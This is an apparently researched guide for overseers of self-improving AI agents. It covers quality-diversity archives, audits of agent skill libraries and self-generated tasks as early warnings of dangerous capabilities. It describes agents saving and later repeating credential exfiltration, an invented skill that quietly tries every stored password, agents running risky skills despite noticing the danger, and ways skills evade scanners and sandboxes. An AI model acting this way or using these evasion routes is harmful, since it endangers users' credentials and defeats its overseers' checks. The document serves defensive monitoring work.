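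The last problem is that a harmless script can replace a worrying one in the grid. When the alarm sounds in week 4, the overseer opens the script that scores 52 and finds that it reads documentation and downloads code libraries from three public servers. Nothing in it is worrying, and she might conclude that the agent has learned to look things up. But the log of parents shows that both new border scripts descend from the cell's earlier script, which scored 30. That script is no longer in the grid, but the week 3 snapshot shows that it searched configuration files for passwords and tried them on three servers. The later script took its cell by fixing more bugs, so the jump in quality came from replacing one behaviour with another, not from improving the same one.

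Weekly snapshots only partly solve this. A script can be stored and replaced between two snapshots, and a script that never beats a cell's occupant is never stored. To catch these, she has to log every script the system tests. She could also keep a second grid on the same axes that retains the script with the highest risk score in each cell, so that a high-risk script isn't lost merely because it is bad at fixing bugs.

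### Axes that the system learns for itself

If people keep choosing the wrong features, a program might find better ones. *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (Grillotti and Cully, 2021) tested AURORA, an algorithm that learns its descriptors from a robot's raw sensor data. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress data into a few numbers and rebuild the original from them. Those numbers (ten by default) become the descriptor.

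AURORA alternates between two phases. In the first, it searches much as MAP-Elites does, but instead of using a grid, it stores a behaviour if its descriptor is far enough from those already stored. In the second, it trains the autoencoder on the data from all the behaviours in the archive, then recalculates their descriptors.

Grillotti and Cully compared AURORA with a search that used descriptors chosen by hand. In one simulated task, a six-legged robot had to reach many different places, and the hand-chosen descriptor was its final position. AURORA used pictures taken from above, which also showed the robot's legs and the direction it faced. When AURORA described each picture with more than two numbers, it found a wider range of final postures than the other search, and in some runs it found behaviours that rolled the robot onto its back.

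In another task, a robot arm pushed a puck around a table. Sorting by the puck's final position treats all routes to the same spot as one behaviour. AURORA, which used the puck's whole path, found more varied routes to each area. These results show that learned descriptors can reduce the problems of unchosen axes and overly broad cells.

The improvement depends on what the sensors record. AURORA could find new postures because the pictures contained them. The equivalent data for a software agent would be a log of its actions, and a learned descriptor can't reflect anything missing from that log. Compression may also remove the most important information. The version of AURORA whose descriptor had only two numbers covered fewer postures than versions with more. An autoencoder is trained to rebuild the data as a whole, so its descriptor may well leave out one dangerous command in a log of 10,000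 ordinary ones.

*Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) compared AURORA with MAP-Elites and found that learned descriptors reduced performance only very slightly. Their larger drawback is that they make the archive harder to read. An overseer can write a condition such as "six machines, 100 files" into a tripwire, but "0.7 on the third number" has no obvious meaning.

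The meaning of a learned descriptor also changes over time. Grillotti and Cully retrained their autoencoder after rounds 10, 30, 60, 100, 150 and so on, and each retraining changed every stored behaviour's descriptor. *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2022) describes the same recalculation. A behaviour may therefore appear in a new region of a later snapshot only because the autoencoder was retrained. AURORA can also drop stored behaviours when it adjusts the minimum distance between them, so a behaviour's disappearance doesn't suggest tampering the way it would in basic MAP-Elites.

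A learned map of behaviours can be hard to read even when it isn't changing. In one maze task, the images contained no information beyond the robot's final position, so an orderly two-dimensional map was possible. But some behaviours that ended close together in the maze were far apart on the learned map. When Grillotti and Cully trained a new autoencoder on the same stored behaviours, the map became more coherent. The original map seems to have been disordered because its autoencoder learned gradually.

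An overseer can avoid some of these difficulties by saving the raw sensor data in each snapshot. She can then run a single autoencoder over all her snapshots, so they share the same axes. She can also let the search use learned descriptors while she reads its results on axes she chooses. Grillotti and Cully did this to measure AURORA's coverage, sorting its behaviours by position into a 40-by-40 grid. In the bug-fixing example, the learned descriptors would help the search keep scripts that differ in ways nobody had thought of, and the overseer could still set a clear tripwire on the grid of machines and files.

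*Discovering Unsupervised Behaviours from Full-State Trajectories* (2022) recommends AURORA for cases where the robot's capabilities are unknown, which makes a descriptor hard to define. Overseers of open-ended agents face much the same problem. However, all these experiments used simulated robots and measured variety. None tested whether a person could spot a harmful behaviour early by looking at a learned map.

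### Stored gaits and a missing leg

An archive can also turn out to be useful in ways that nobody checked when adding its items. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) showed this with a real six-legged robot that had to keep walking after they damaged it.

They first ran MAP-Elites on a simulation of the undamaged robot. Thirty-six numbers controlled each gait. Quality was walking speed, and the descriptor was the proportion of time each of the six legs spent on the ground. Five possible values per leg gave 15,625 cells, and the search filled about 13,000 of them. Nobody had yet tried these gaits on the physical robot, damaged or undamaged.

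The researchers then tested the robot with one leg shortened, one leg unpowered, one leg missing, or two legs missing. The robot chose a promising gait from the archive, tried it, and measured its speed. If the gait did badly, the program also lowered its predictions for similar gaits, and the robot tried one from another part of the archive. In these four conditions, it typically found a workable gait in about a minute, after a median of eight trials. The new gaits were three to seven times as fast as a standard hand-designed gait on the same damaged robot. With one leg missing, the median speed was 0.21 metres per second, against 0.04 for the standard gait.

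The trial and error succeeded because of the archive. When the researchers applied the same kind of trial and error directly to the 36 control numbers, without the stored gaits, they found no working controller.

This is good evidence that a stored item's score doesn't limit how useful the item can be later. A mediocre gait can be the best one available after a robot loses a leg. By analogy, a script that scores poorly under today's permissions might become valuable to an agent that gains a new tool or loses a restriction. An overseer should therefore run stored items, including those with low scores, under changed conditions as well as those in which the system scored them.

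Cully and colleagues built their archive so that the robot could recover from damage, and the robot used its gaits for walking throughout. Nobody had checked which gaits would work with which injury, but the experiment doesn't show that an archive will produce a use its designers never imagined.

Their map was also easy to read, at least in hindsight. Many of the gaits that worked for the robot with a missing leg were in the part of the grid that relied least on that leg. An inspector who knew about the injury could have guessed where to look. But the researchers repeated the experiment with six descriptors drawn at random from a list of 63, and the robot still recovered about as well. So an archive may be just as useful to a system even when a human can learn very little from its axes about how the system could use it.

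### Keeping a search out of forbidden cells

An overseer would rather keep the system out of a forbidden cell than learn that it has come close. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a benchmark to test how far this is possible. It would build on the innovation engine, a 2015 system that used MAP-Elites to evolve pictures and sorted them by the labels an image-recognition network gave them.

The search would have a list of desired niches and a list of forbidden ones. Researchers would choose which stored pictures reproduce, aiming to find a high-scoring picture for every desired niche but never for a forbidden one. For example, the search might have to produce a convincing teapot and violin but never a convincing rifle. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest using how the niches relate in meaning, so a search that must avoid rifles might also stop breeding from pistols. They also suggest an easier version,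 in which a search finds as many new ways to control a robot as possible without ever testing one that makes the robot crash into a wall.

No one appears to have published results on either version. In 2026, Sheth and colleagues were still calling for safety benchmarks designed for open-ended systems.

The closest experiment is probably in *Guided Safe Shooting* (Paolo, Thomas and colleagues, 2022), which used two simulated machines. One was a pendulum that had to swing upright without passing through a forbidden range of angles. The other, Acrobot, was a double pendulum whose reward increased with the height of its tip, but the tip had to stay below a set height. A program learned to predict how each machine would move, then planned each action by running MAP-Elites on those predictions.

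The researchers changed two of MAP-Elites' rules. Each cell kept the plan with the lowest predicted safety cost, using reward only to break ties. New plans descended only from plans with a predicted cost of zero, supplemented by random plans when there were too few. Acrobot spent 1.1% of its time in its unsafe zone, compared with 25.6% under ordinary MAP-Elites. The pendulum's unsafe time fell from 3.0% to 0.6%, although the margins of error overlap. Acrobot's average reward also fell, from 2.12 to 1.64, because its reward and safety limit conflicted.

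The archive probably doesn't explain this success. Paolo and colleagues also tested a much simpler planner, which made up random sequences of actions and chose the one with the lowest predicted cost. It did about as well, and was unsafe 1.1% of the time on Acrobot and 0.35% on the pendulum. The safety check on predicted outcomes seems to have mattered more than selective breeding, but the check depended on accurate predictions, and no version reduced unsafe time to zero. Ecoffet and colleagues' benchmark is stricter, because a single strong solution in a forbidden niche counts as a failure.

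Sheth and colleagues suggest a related precaution: confining exploration to a small neighbourhood around behaviours already known to be safe. In the bug-fixing example, the overseer could exclude border cells as parents, which would remove 3 of the search's 13 possible parents after week 4. This would reduce the number of attempts next to the forbidden region but wouldn't prevent a long jump into it. It could also keep the search from finding some useful designs, since these often have ancestors in distant parts of the grid, and some of those ancestors might be in border cells.

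The picture benchmark would help with early warning as well as prevention. Some searches would fill a forbidden niche, and their earlier snapshots would show whether the surrounding niches had filled first and how long before. Researchers could estimate the rate of false alarms by counting the searches in which the surrounding niches filled but no forbidden picture followed. Because the forbidden items would only be pictures, researchers could let searches fill forbidden niches as often as they liked.

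## Reading a library of skills

An overseer can see where a script falls in a grid, but she has to open it to learn what it does. In a skill library, she can start with the scripts themselves. Each has a name and a description, and many are short enough to read in a few minutes. How much she can learn from them depends on how the agent writes, checks and retrieves its skills.

### How Voyager adds a skill

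Voyager, the Minecraft agent, has a simple version of the whole process. Wang and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Choose a task. GPT-4 receives the agent's inventory, health and surroundings, along with the tasks it has completed and failed so far. The prompt asks for a next task that serves the goal of discovering "as many diverse things as possible" without being too hard.
2. Write a program. GPT-4 gets the game's basic commands and the most relevant skills from the library, and writes a function. The prompt asks for generic code, because later functions will build on it.
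3. Run it. The game returns feedback, such as a message that an iron chestplate needs seven more ingots. The code interpreter returns errors, for instance when the program tries to craft an acacia axe, which doesn't exist in Minecraft.
4. Check it. A second instance of GPT-4 reads the task and the agent's state, and judges whether the program succeeded. If it failed, this instance also suggests what to change.
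5. Revise or give up. GPT-4 rewrites the program using the feedback, errors and suggestions. After four failed rounds, Voyager drops the task and asks for another.
6. Store it. Once a program passes the check, a cheaper model, GPT-3.5, writes a description of it. Another model turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Voyager files the program under that embedding.
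7. Retrieve it. When a new task arrives, GPT-3.5 drafts a general suggestion for solving it. Voyager combines the suggestion with feedback from the game, computes an embedding, and fetches the five programs whose descriptions are closest.

Voyager finds a skill by its description and then runs its code. If GPT-3.5 describes a program badly, the program may go unused or be retrieved for the wrong tasks. An overseer needs the description to predict when the agent will load a skill, and the code to know what the skill will do.

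The check in step 4 tests whether a program achieved its task, but not how. A program that collected iron by emptying another player's chest could pass. A language model does this check and can make mistakes, so some stored programs may not work.

The library omits programs that failed all four rounds, but the list of failed tasks goes back into the prompt in step 1. An overseer who logs these prompts can therefore see what the agent has been trying and failing to do. When a task moves from the failed list to the completed list, she also learns roughly when the agent gained a new ability.

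### From programs to SKILL.md folders

Voyager stores only code. In the SKILL.md folders that current agents use, the main file is a document telling the agent when the skill applies, which steps to follow and what it needs to know. Scripts are optional, so a dangerous skill may contain no code.

Some skills aren't text. *Dynamic Agent Skills* finds six things that researchers call skills, including adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained for a particular ability. Nobody can read an adapter, so an overseer can only test what the model does with it. Some systems also distil written skills into a model's weights. A skill's file might then disappear from the library because the model no longer needs to look it up, so a missing file doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost the ability.

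The methods for writing skills differ in what they learn from. *Practice Makes Unsafe* describes six of them:

- EvoSkill learns from failures. One agent diagnoses what went wrong and proposes a new skill or an edit, and another writes the files.
- SkillsVote learns only from successes.
- SkillClaw and AutoSkill process every session, whatever the outcome.
- SkillOpt maintains a single document. It makes up to four edits at a time, and keeps them only if the agent's score improves on a replay of past tasks.
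- Hermes, an agent with its own built-in method, starts a background review after a task. The review writes the skill, so the conversation in which the agent did its work may contain no sign that anything was saved.

These systems also load skills differently. EvoSkill gives the agent every active skill, while AutoSkill retrieves up to five. Hermes shows the model an index of names and descriptions, and the model opens the ones it selects.

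An agent may ignore many of the skills it has written, and those it uses may not help much. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of generating skills on 20 tasks, chosen because an agent usually failed them without a skill. Six models were used to write the skills. With one of those models, the agent used 49% to 58% of the skills produced by three of the methods and 83% of those produced by the fourth, a structured pipeline. Yet it solved 17% of the tasks with the pipeline's skills, compared with 27% to 34% with skills from the other three methods and 75% with human-written skills.

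Zhong and colleagues also found that repeated revision helped mainly when the agent received outside feedback. Agents that revised skills using only their own judgement tended to drift. An overseer should therefore expect many edits that are unrelated to growing ability.

### A reading procedure

The procedure below starts by narrowing down which skills to read, so that the overseer spends most of her time on a few. Its steps are common in security audits, but nobody appears to have tested the sequence on an agent's own skills as an early warning of dangerous capabilities.

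1. List what is new since the last snapshot. Compare the full text of every file, because several methods rewrite skills in place under their old names. *Dynamic Agent Skills* lists ten ways in which a library can change, including merging, splitting and pruning, and a count of new files would miss most of them.
2. Read the code and instructions before the description. The overseer can then write her own one-line summary and compare it with the agent's.
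3. List the permissions and outside calls the skill needs. These include the files it reads or changes, the machines it contacts, the commands it runs and any passwords it uses. Beside each, note whether the skill's purpose requires it.
4. Follow the functions it calls, down to the basic commands. Include anything it downloads when it runs.
5. Run it in a sandbox, meaning a sealed environment that logs every action. Supply realistic fake files and passwords, and try several inputs.
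6. Check the retrieval logs to see how often the agent loads the skill, and for which tasks.

Suppose a weekly comparison turns up this invented skill:

```python
def check_services(subnet):
    """Report which internal services are running."""
    for machine in list_machines(subnet):
        report(machine, open_session(machine))
```

The new skill's description seems accurate and its code is routine. But `open_session` is an older skill, and the comparison shows that the agent edited it this week. It used to log in with a password a person had supplied. Now, if that password fails, it tries every password it can find in the company's configuration files. An overseer who read only the new skill would have missed this change to a familiar file.

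A sandbox run could miss it too, because the new code never runs if the supplied password works on the test machine. The overseer has to set up a machine where the password fails, and she would probably think of this only after reading the function. Once she has seen the skill get into that machine, her watchlist entry for getting into other machines applies, even if the logs show that the agent has never loaded the skill.

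### Why no program can do all the reading

If skills can contain arbitrary code, no program can reliably report to an overseer what every skill would do. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of a program's behaviour rather than its text. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide correctly in every case which ones have it.

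The argument relies on a result that goes back to Alan Turing, that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever finish running. Suppose a perfect checker could determine whether any program will ever send out a password. For any program P, one could write a program Q that runs P in isolation, discards its output, and then sends out a password. Q sends the password exactly when P finishes, so the checker's verdict on Q would reveal whether P finishes. Since no program can determine this for every P, the perfect checker can't exist.

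The theorem rules out only a checker that always answers and is always right. A less ambitious checker can answer "don't know" and pass the skill to a person, or it can accept only skills built from a short list of harmless commands. The second approach would reject many good skills but would be safe if the list really is harmless. Cutting off a sandbox's network connection stops the code from sending a password out, so an overseer who does this doesn't need to predict whether it would.

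Most skills are also much simpler than the programs in the proof. In SKILL.md folders, ambiguous English is often a bigger obstacle than undecidable code. An instruction to "sync the settings as usual" has no fixed behaviour, because the result depends on which model reads it and how that model interprets "usual".

### What the different kinds of audit catch

Security researchers have measured how well automated audits find malicious skills that outsiders wrote. The simplest audit is static reading, in which a program searches a skill's files for suspicious patterns such as web requests or the names of password files. It takes less than a second per skill, but it can miss harm that depends on where the skill runs.

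*Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a file-organising skill that sends every ".json" file away "for review". The rule looks ordinary unless the folder contains a file of login details called auth.json.

A language-model judge can read the same files for their meaning, so it may catch an instruction that no pattern covers. But it also tends to flag harmless files. On a set of 50 malicious and 50 harmless skills, Lan and Xiao found that one scanner caught 70% of the malicious skills using rules and 98% with a language-model judge. With the judge, it also flagged 90% of the harmless ones.

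Their own method runs the skill in a sandbox. It first identifies which tools the skill might use, then generates a plausible task and fills the sandbox with suitable files and fake credentials. An agent does the task, and a language model judges the log. This caught 88% of the malicious skills and flagged 8% of the harmless ones, or four out of 50.

*SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners on larger collections. One contained 299 harmless skills and 157 malicious ones, which earlier researchers had found in public registries and confirmed as malicious from their behaviour. The table shows some results from both papers.

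| Kind of audit | Test set | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules (SkillScanner) | 100 skills, Lan and Xiao | 70% | 12% |
| Language-model judge (SkillScanner) | Same | 98% | 90% |
| Sandbox runs (Runtime Skill Audit) | Same | 88% | 8% |
| Rules (Cisco Skill Scanner) | 456 public skills, Ou and colleagues | 7% | 4% |
| Rules and a small language model (Cisco Skill Scanner) | Same | 82% | 26% |
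| Extracted evidence and a small language model (SkillLite) | Same | 74% | 5% |

Test sets that researchers build themselves can make an audit look better than it is. In a comparison by Ou and colleagues, Cisco's rules caught 71% of the malicious skills in one collection but only 7% of those from public registries. Their own system, SkillLite, fell from 96% to 74%. Most of the language-model scanners they compared used a small model that fits on a local computer, so a larger one might do better.

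SkillLite also provides some evidence for step 3 of the reading procedure. Fixed programs first collect everything security-related that the skill does. A language model then reads the main file, lists the abilities the skill's stated purpose should require, and compares that list with what the programs collected. When Ou and colleagues removed the list of expected abilities, the share of malicious skills that SkillLite missed on one test set rose from 4% to 71%.

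Sandbox runs caught disguised malicious skills much better than static scanners did, though in a test that favored the sandbox. Lan and Xiao took 20 malicious skills and had a program rewrite them repeatedly to look harmless. One static scanner went from catching all of them to catching none after one round, and another caught none after two. The sandbox method still caught 19 or 20 in every round. But the program kept the versions that best fooled the static scanners, not the sandbox. An attacker trying to fool the sandbox might make the skill wait for a particular date, or for a file that the sandbox lacks. Lan and Xiao accept that a clean run doesn't prove a skill safe.

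Some of the sandbox method's detections also come from reading. In one case, a skill for tidying reports contained a script that would have sent the agent's login details to an outside server. The agent opened the script during its task, saw what it would do, and refused to run it. Lan and Xiao count this as a detection even though the script never ran.

An overseer shouldn't rely on the agent to notice that a skill is dangerous. In *OpenSkillRisk*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless tasks along with 263 risky skills from public marketplaces. The safest combination of model and agent software took an unsafe action in about 17% of cases, and the least safe did so in 53%. Some agents recognised the danger and went ahead anyway. If an agent refuses to run a skill in the sandbox, the overseer should treat the refusal as a warning about the skill, because another model might run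 it.

A more basic weakness of these audits for early warning is that they mostly look for a mismatch between what a skill does and what it is supposed to do, and a dangerous skill may match its description perfectly. Ou and colleagues report that SkillLite's remaining misses were mainly cases where sensitive behaviour seemed to fit the skill's stated purpose. So the overseer also has to ask what the skill lets the agent do that it couldn't do at the last snapshot.

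On the other hand, an agent with nothing to hide has no reason to disguise its code or split it across files. Static reading might therefore work better on self-written skills than on malicious ones, though none of these experiments measured this.

### How common dangerous skills are

Audits of public skills in 2026 produced very different figures, largely because they counted different things. The audit of about 31,000 skills that found 26.1% of them vulnerable counted exploitable weaknesses. Ou and colleagues report that another audit collected 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 (0.16%) as malicious. They also cite Cisco's estimate that a single campaign had planted over 800 malicious skills in one registry, roughly 20% of the total.

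Liu and colleagues began with 175,891 public skills and narrowed them down to 1,799 risky candidates, or about 1%. They were looking for good test cases, so the 1% isn't an estimate of how many public skills are risky.

None of these figures measures how often an agent writes a dangerous skill for itself, but they do show why an automated audit is better for choosing which skills to read than for deciding which are dangerous. If the sandbox method still caught 88% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 8% of harmless ones in the collection of 98,380, and the 157 confirmed cases were the only malicious ones, it would catch about 138 of them and flag nearly 7,900 harmless skills. That is about 57 false alarms for every malicious skill caught.

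If a single agent writes 40 harmless skills a week, the same method would flag about three. A person could read those carefully, but a rule that shut the agent down at every flag would stop it most weeks.

### From one unsafe task to the next

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (August 2026) studies "skill misevolution", in which an agent does something unsafe, saves the procedure as a skill, and later repeats the harm without being asked.

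In one case, a user asks the coding agent Claude Code to add a Git hook, a small script that runs automatically when a programmer changes versions of a project. The user wants the hook to read local configuration files, which may contain passwords, and send them to "the team's endpoint". The user also asks the agent to save this as the standard convention, and AutoSkill turns it into a skill. Much later, in a new session, someone asks for the standard Git hooks for a fresh copy of a project. The agent loads the skill and writes a hook that sends the configuration files to an outside server. Without the skill, the same agent writes a hook that only copies files locally.

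The benchmark contains 525 tasks, arranged in 25 episodes of 21. An episode works as follows:

1. The agent does three malicious tasks, and the method updates the skill library.
2. The agent does three related harmless tasks, and the method updates the library again.
3. The agent repeats this cycle twice more, for 18 tasks in all.
4. The researchers export the library and start a new session. The agent does three harmless tasks with that library, which no longer changes.

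Each task starts in a new container with a new conversation, so only the library carries over. The researchers also checked that an agent with no library stayed safe on the harmless tasks. They tested Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw with five of the methods described above, and Hermes also with its built-in method, for 21 combinations.

Harm in the new session normally has to pass three gates. At authoring, the method writes an unsafe procedure into a skill. At retrieval, a later task loads that skill. At execution, the agent follows it and causes harm. All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them, and 15 caused harm in the new session. (A second set of language-model judges put the last figure at 14.)

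The stage at which harm stopped depended on both the agent and the method. EvoSkill's libraries led to harm with every agent, in 25% to 31% of new-session tasks. SkillOpt wrote very broadly worded unsafe skills on OpenClaw, but the agent never retrieved them in the new session. In 12 of the 15 harmful combinations, the agent completed more of its harmless work in the new session than it did without a library, so an operator who checked only task performance would have missed the harm.

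### Why an alarm on unsafe text isn't enough

An alarm set to sound whenever the AI judge rated any skill's content 3 or more out of 5 would have sounded for all 21 combinations, including the six that caused no harm in the new session. An overseer couldn't have used it to decide which system needed attention first.

The alarm would also have sounded for most agents that had been given no malicious tasks. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones as a control, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, but 15 of the 21 combinations still had at least one skill that the judge rated unsafe.

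Some of those ratings may be mistakes. Three people labelled about 100 of the skills, and the judge had flagged four of the 60 or so that a majority of the labellers considered safe. At that rate, a library of 30 safe skills would have about an 87% chance of containing at least one false flag. The sample deliberately included borderline skills, so the false-flag rate for ordinary skills is probably lower.

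An alarm that also required the agent to load an unsafe skill would have avoided two false alarms and still covered all 15 harmful combinations. But the retrieval logs didn't capture every route to harm. On Codex with EvoSkill, the agent loaded a skill rated unsafe in 13% of new-session tasks but caused harm in at least 25%. In one Codex episode with AutoSkill, the agent wrote a hook that sent out configuration files, although the log recorded no unsafe retrieval. An overseer can use these logs to decide which skills to read first, but the absence of a logged retrieval doesn't show that a skill is safe.

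The overseer would also have had little time. In two combinations that the researchers studied more closely, harm in the new session rose from 16.0% with no malicious tasks to 35.3% after three, but only to 41.3% after nine. (The 16.0% is puzzling, because agents without skill evolution caused almost no harm in the main experiment.) The first update caused most of the increase, and the next harmless task could have triggered the harm. For this kind of danger, she would need to read each update before the agent can use it, since a weekly snapshot could easily come too late.

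The unsafe skills didn't look very suspicious, either. The judge scored each one for stealth, where 3 means the skill looks plausible but questionable under careful review, and 4 means it looks legitimate to anyone except a security-focused reviewer. Average scores ranged from 3.0 to 4.2, and 11 of the 21 combinations averaged at least 4. The Git skill scored 4, even though its content got the worst possible safety rating.

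If these stealth scores are right, a programmer who skims the library for anything odd will miss many of the unsafe skills. She would do better by asking a specific question about each skill, such as where its data goes. But the scores are a language model's guess about what people would overlook. The human labellers judged whether skills were unsafe, and the study doesn't report how many unsafe skills an unprepared reader would have missed.

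### Repairing the library

The researchers also built SafeEvolve, which can be added to any of these methods. When a method proposes a skill, a language model reads it along with its history, gives it a risk score and marks the unsafe passages. A second prompt instructs a model to delete or narrow those passages without adding anything. The repaired skill replaces the original only if it still loads and has a lower risk score. Otherwise the original goes into the library with the audit attached.

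When the agent uses its skills, SafeEvolve also ranks them by usefulness and risk, and counts how often each was in use when harm occurred. It retires a skill after two such cases.

The researchers tested it on OpenClaw with AutoSkill and EvoSkill. In the new session, harm fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, and the share of tasks in which the agent loaded an unsafe skill fell from 35.3% to 8.7%. But the share of harmless work the agent completed also fell, by 12.7 percentage points, because some repairs had removed steps it needed.

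A variant called SafeEvolve-UP replays a small set of harmless tasks before it accepts a repair, and it quarantines doubtful skills so they can be restored later. It lost only 1.3 points on harmless tasks, and its harm rate was 5.3%.

Other approaches did nearly as well or better. SecureClaw, an existing tool that applies fixed security rules to OpenClaw, reduced harm to 4.7%, or 7 harmful tasks out of 150, compared with 6 for SafeEvolve. The agent also completed 6.7 percentage points more of its harmless work with SecureClaw.

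Another comparison used a system that managed the library by usefulness alone, without reading any skill for safety. It cut harm to 8.0%, but the whole improvement came from EvoSkill, where harm fell from 28% to zero. With AutoSkill, the number of harmful tasks rose from 11 to 12, while SafeEvolve reduced it to 5. AutoSkill's unsafe skills were often useful, so judging skills only by usefulness gave no grounds for removing them.

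An overseer who installs such a tool should keep the original text of every skill, because the deleted passages may be the best evidence of what the agent has been learning. The repaired library will make the agent look safer than its behaviour justifies. SafeEvolve only reduced the share of malicious tasks the agent completed from 70% to 66%.

### Unsafe habits and new abilities

Several features of the study limit how far its results apply. All four agents ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, which also wrote the skills, so a different model might save fewer unsafe procedures or follow them less readily. The researchers planted malicious tasks in nine of every 21 places, far more than most agents would meet. They also built the episodes around three patterns that had produced misevolution in earlier trials. The results show that the problem can occur across many agents and methods, but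 not how often it would occur in ordinary use.

The concern that agents become less safe as they learn predates *Practice Makes Unsafe*, which lists *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao et al., 2025) among earlier studies of how agents' safety and capability change as they adapt. The newer study adds a way to trace a skill from the task that produced it to the task that reuses it. This is more useful to an overseer than a single before-and-after score because she can see at which gate she could have intervened.

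The judge's scores measure bad habits rather than capability, and the study's harm figures don't clearly show new abilities either. Without a library, the same agents completed between 44% and 65% of the malicious tasks, so they could already do much of the harm. The skills led them to do it without being asked. Libraries also raised the completion rate on malicious tasks in 17 of the 21 combinations, including from 44% to 84% with EvoSkill on Hermes. Some of that increase could be a gain in ability, but the agent could also have become more willing to do what it already could, and the completion rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

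## Reading the tasks and environments a system makes for itself

An overseer can get an earlier warning from the tasks a system sets for itself than from its saved skills, because a task has to exist before the agent can solve it. The agent may fail at a task for days, but the overseer can read it on the first day.

A task is weaker evidence of what a system can do than a skill is, because a system can write a task that it has no prospect of solving. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) used language models to invent exercises for a simulated robot that could push objects but not pick them up. The prompt included an instruction to avoid exercises that involved picking things up. Even so, in a trial run that skipped the training and assumed the robot would solve everything, one exercise had it collect fifteen pieces of debris from a building site and sort them into bins.

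How early a task gives warning depends on how the system chooses its tasks. Many systems use an automatic curriculum, in which a program keeps picking tasks slightly beyond what the learner can already do. Voyager's request for tasks that aren't too hard is a simple example. The newest tasks therefore show roughly where the limit of the system's ability is, but the warning may be short because the system may soon solve them.

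### How POET grows its obstacle courses

POET, the system that generates obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged robot, starts with flat ground and an untrained controller, a small neural network that moves the robot's legs. The robot earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points. In their work on POET, Wang and colleagues describe a loop that runs roughly as follows:

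1. Choose parents. A course may produce new courses once its own controller scores at least 200 on it.
2. Mutate. A few numbers define each course, such as the width of its gaps and the height of its stumps. POET randomly changes some of the parents' numbers and makes 512 candidate courses.
3. Filter. Each candidate gets a copy of its parent's controller. POET discards the candidate as too hard if that controller scores below 50, and as too easy if it scores above 300.
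4. Admit. POET ranks the remaining candidates by how much they differ from every course it has admitted so far. Starting with the most novel, it tries out controllers from the other courses, applies the filter again, and admits a few.
5. Train. Each controller practises on its own course.
6. Transfer. At intervals, POET tests every controller on every other course. If a visiting controller does better than the current one, a copy of it takes over.

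POET keeps the numbers that define its retired courses because it needs them to judge novelty, so an overseer could rebuild the whole history of admitted courses. The candidates that POET discards as too hard would be an even earlier sign, but they come from random changes, so they reveal little about the system. Discarded tasks would be more informative if a language model had written them, since they would show what the model had proposed trying.

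Wang and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the lead time. They sorted POET's courses into three bands of difficulty by how many of three thresholds (for stumps, gaps and rough ground) each course exceeded. After creating a course, POET took an average of 638 rounds to solve it in the easiest band, 1,180 in the middle band and 2,178 in the hardest. A run of 25,200 rounds took about ten days, so if all rounds took equally long, these averages come to about 6, 11 and 21 hours.

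The hardest courses gave the longest warning, but even that was less than a tenth of the run. The averages also leave out any course that POET never solved. Each of those would have been a false alarm for someone who took every hard course as a sign that POET would later solve it.

### Why one environment is a poor guide

Wang and colleagues' control experiments show how direct training could mislead an evaluator who finds a worrying environment in an archive. She might copy the environment, train an agent on it directly, and relax if the agent fails.

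They took five courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new controllers on each from scratch, with five attempts per course. The best scores ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, far below the 230 needed. The controllers typically learned to walk as far as a dangerous obstacle and then stand still, which avoided the penalty for falling.

The researchers did better when they started controllers on flat ground and made the obstacles harder step by step, towards those of a chosen course. They used as much training as POET had used on the series of courses leading to it. This often worked for courses in the easiest band but fell well short in the other two. When they ran POET without transfers, it solved no courses in the hardest band.

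Transfers matter because practice in one environment can unexpectedly improve performance in another. In one run, the controller on flat ground learned to shuffle along without fully standing up. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where the copy eventually learned to stand and jump. POET then transferred that controller back to the flat course, where it became a faster walker. When the researchers kept training the old controller on flat ground without transfers, it never learned to stand. An overseer who watched only the flat course would have had no warning that the robot's gait was about to change.

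Later systems show similar effects. Faldor and colleagues ran OMNI-EPIC five times on 25 tasks. Robots that began with the controller from a similar solved task succeeded on a median of 63.2% of tasks, compared with 36.8% for robots that began from scratch. In *COvolve* (2026), language models wrote both the environments and the agents' programs. Training directly on the hardest environment failed, but working up to it through easier ones had some success.

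This is good evidence that a system can fail a direct test of an ability and still be able to acquire it. It is weaker evidence that abilities usually develop indirectly, because Wang and colleagues chose their test courses from ones POET had already solved. They also say that POET can't guarantee that it will reach a target chosen in advance. Its controllers were tiny, with two hidden layers of 40 units. A large language model that already knows a lot about computer networks might need far fewer stepping stones to learn to attack one.

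### Tasks that a language model writes as code

POET can only vary its obstacles within set limits, so it won't invent a task that involves fraud. OMNI-EPIC has a much wider range because language models write its tasks in Python. It currently works within one physics simulator, but its designers hope eventually to let it write any simulator.

To create a new task, the system draws one at random from the archive and gives a language model up to five solved and five failed tasks that resemble it. The model describes a new task in English, meant to be learnable for the robot and interesting to people. It then writes code for the simulated world, the reward that guides training, and a function that checks whether the robot has succeeded. If the code crashes, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to five times.

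A different language model compares the task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it isn't interestingly new. If the task passes, the system trains a controller on it for about an hour. When the robot fails, the system can revise the task, for instance by simplifying the world, and let the robot try again. If the task remains unsolved, the system labels it as unsolved and adds it to the archive.

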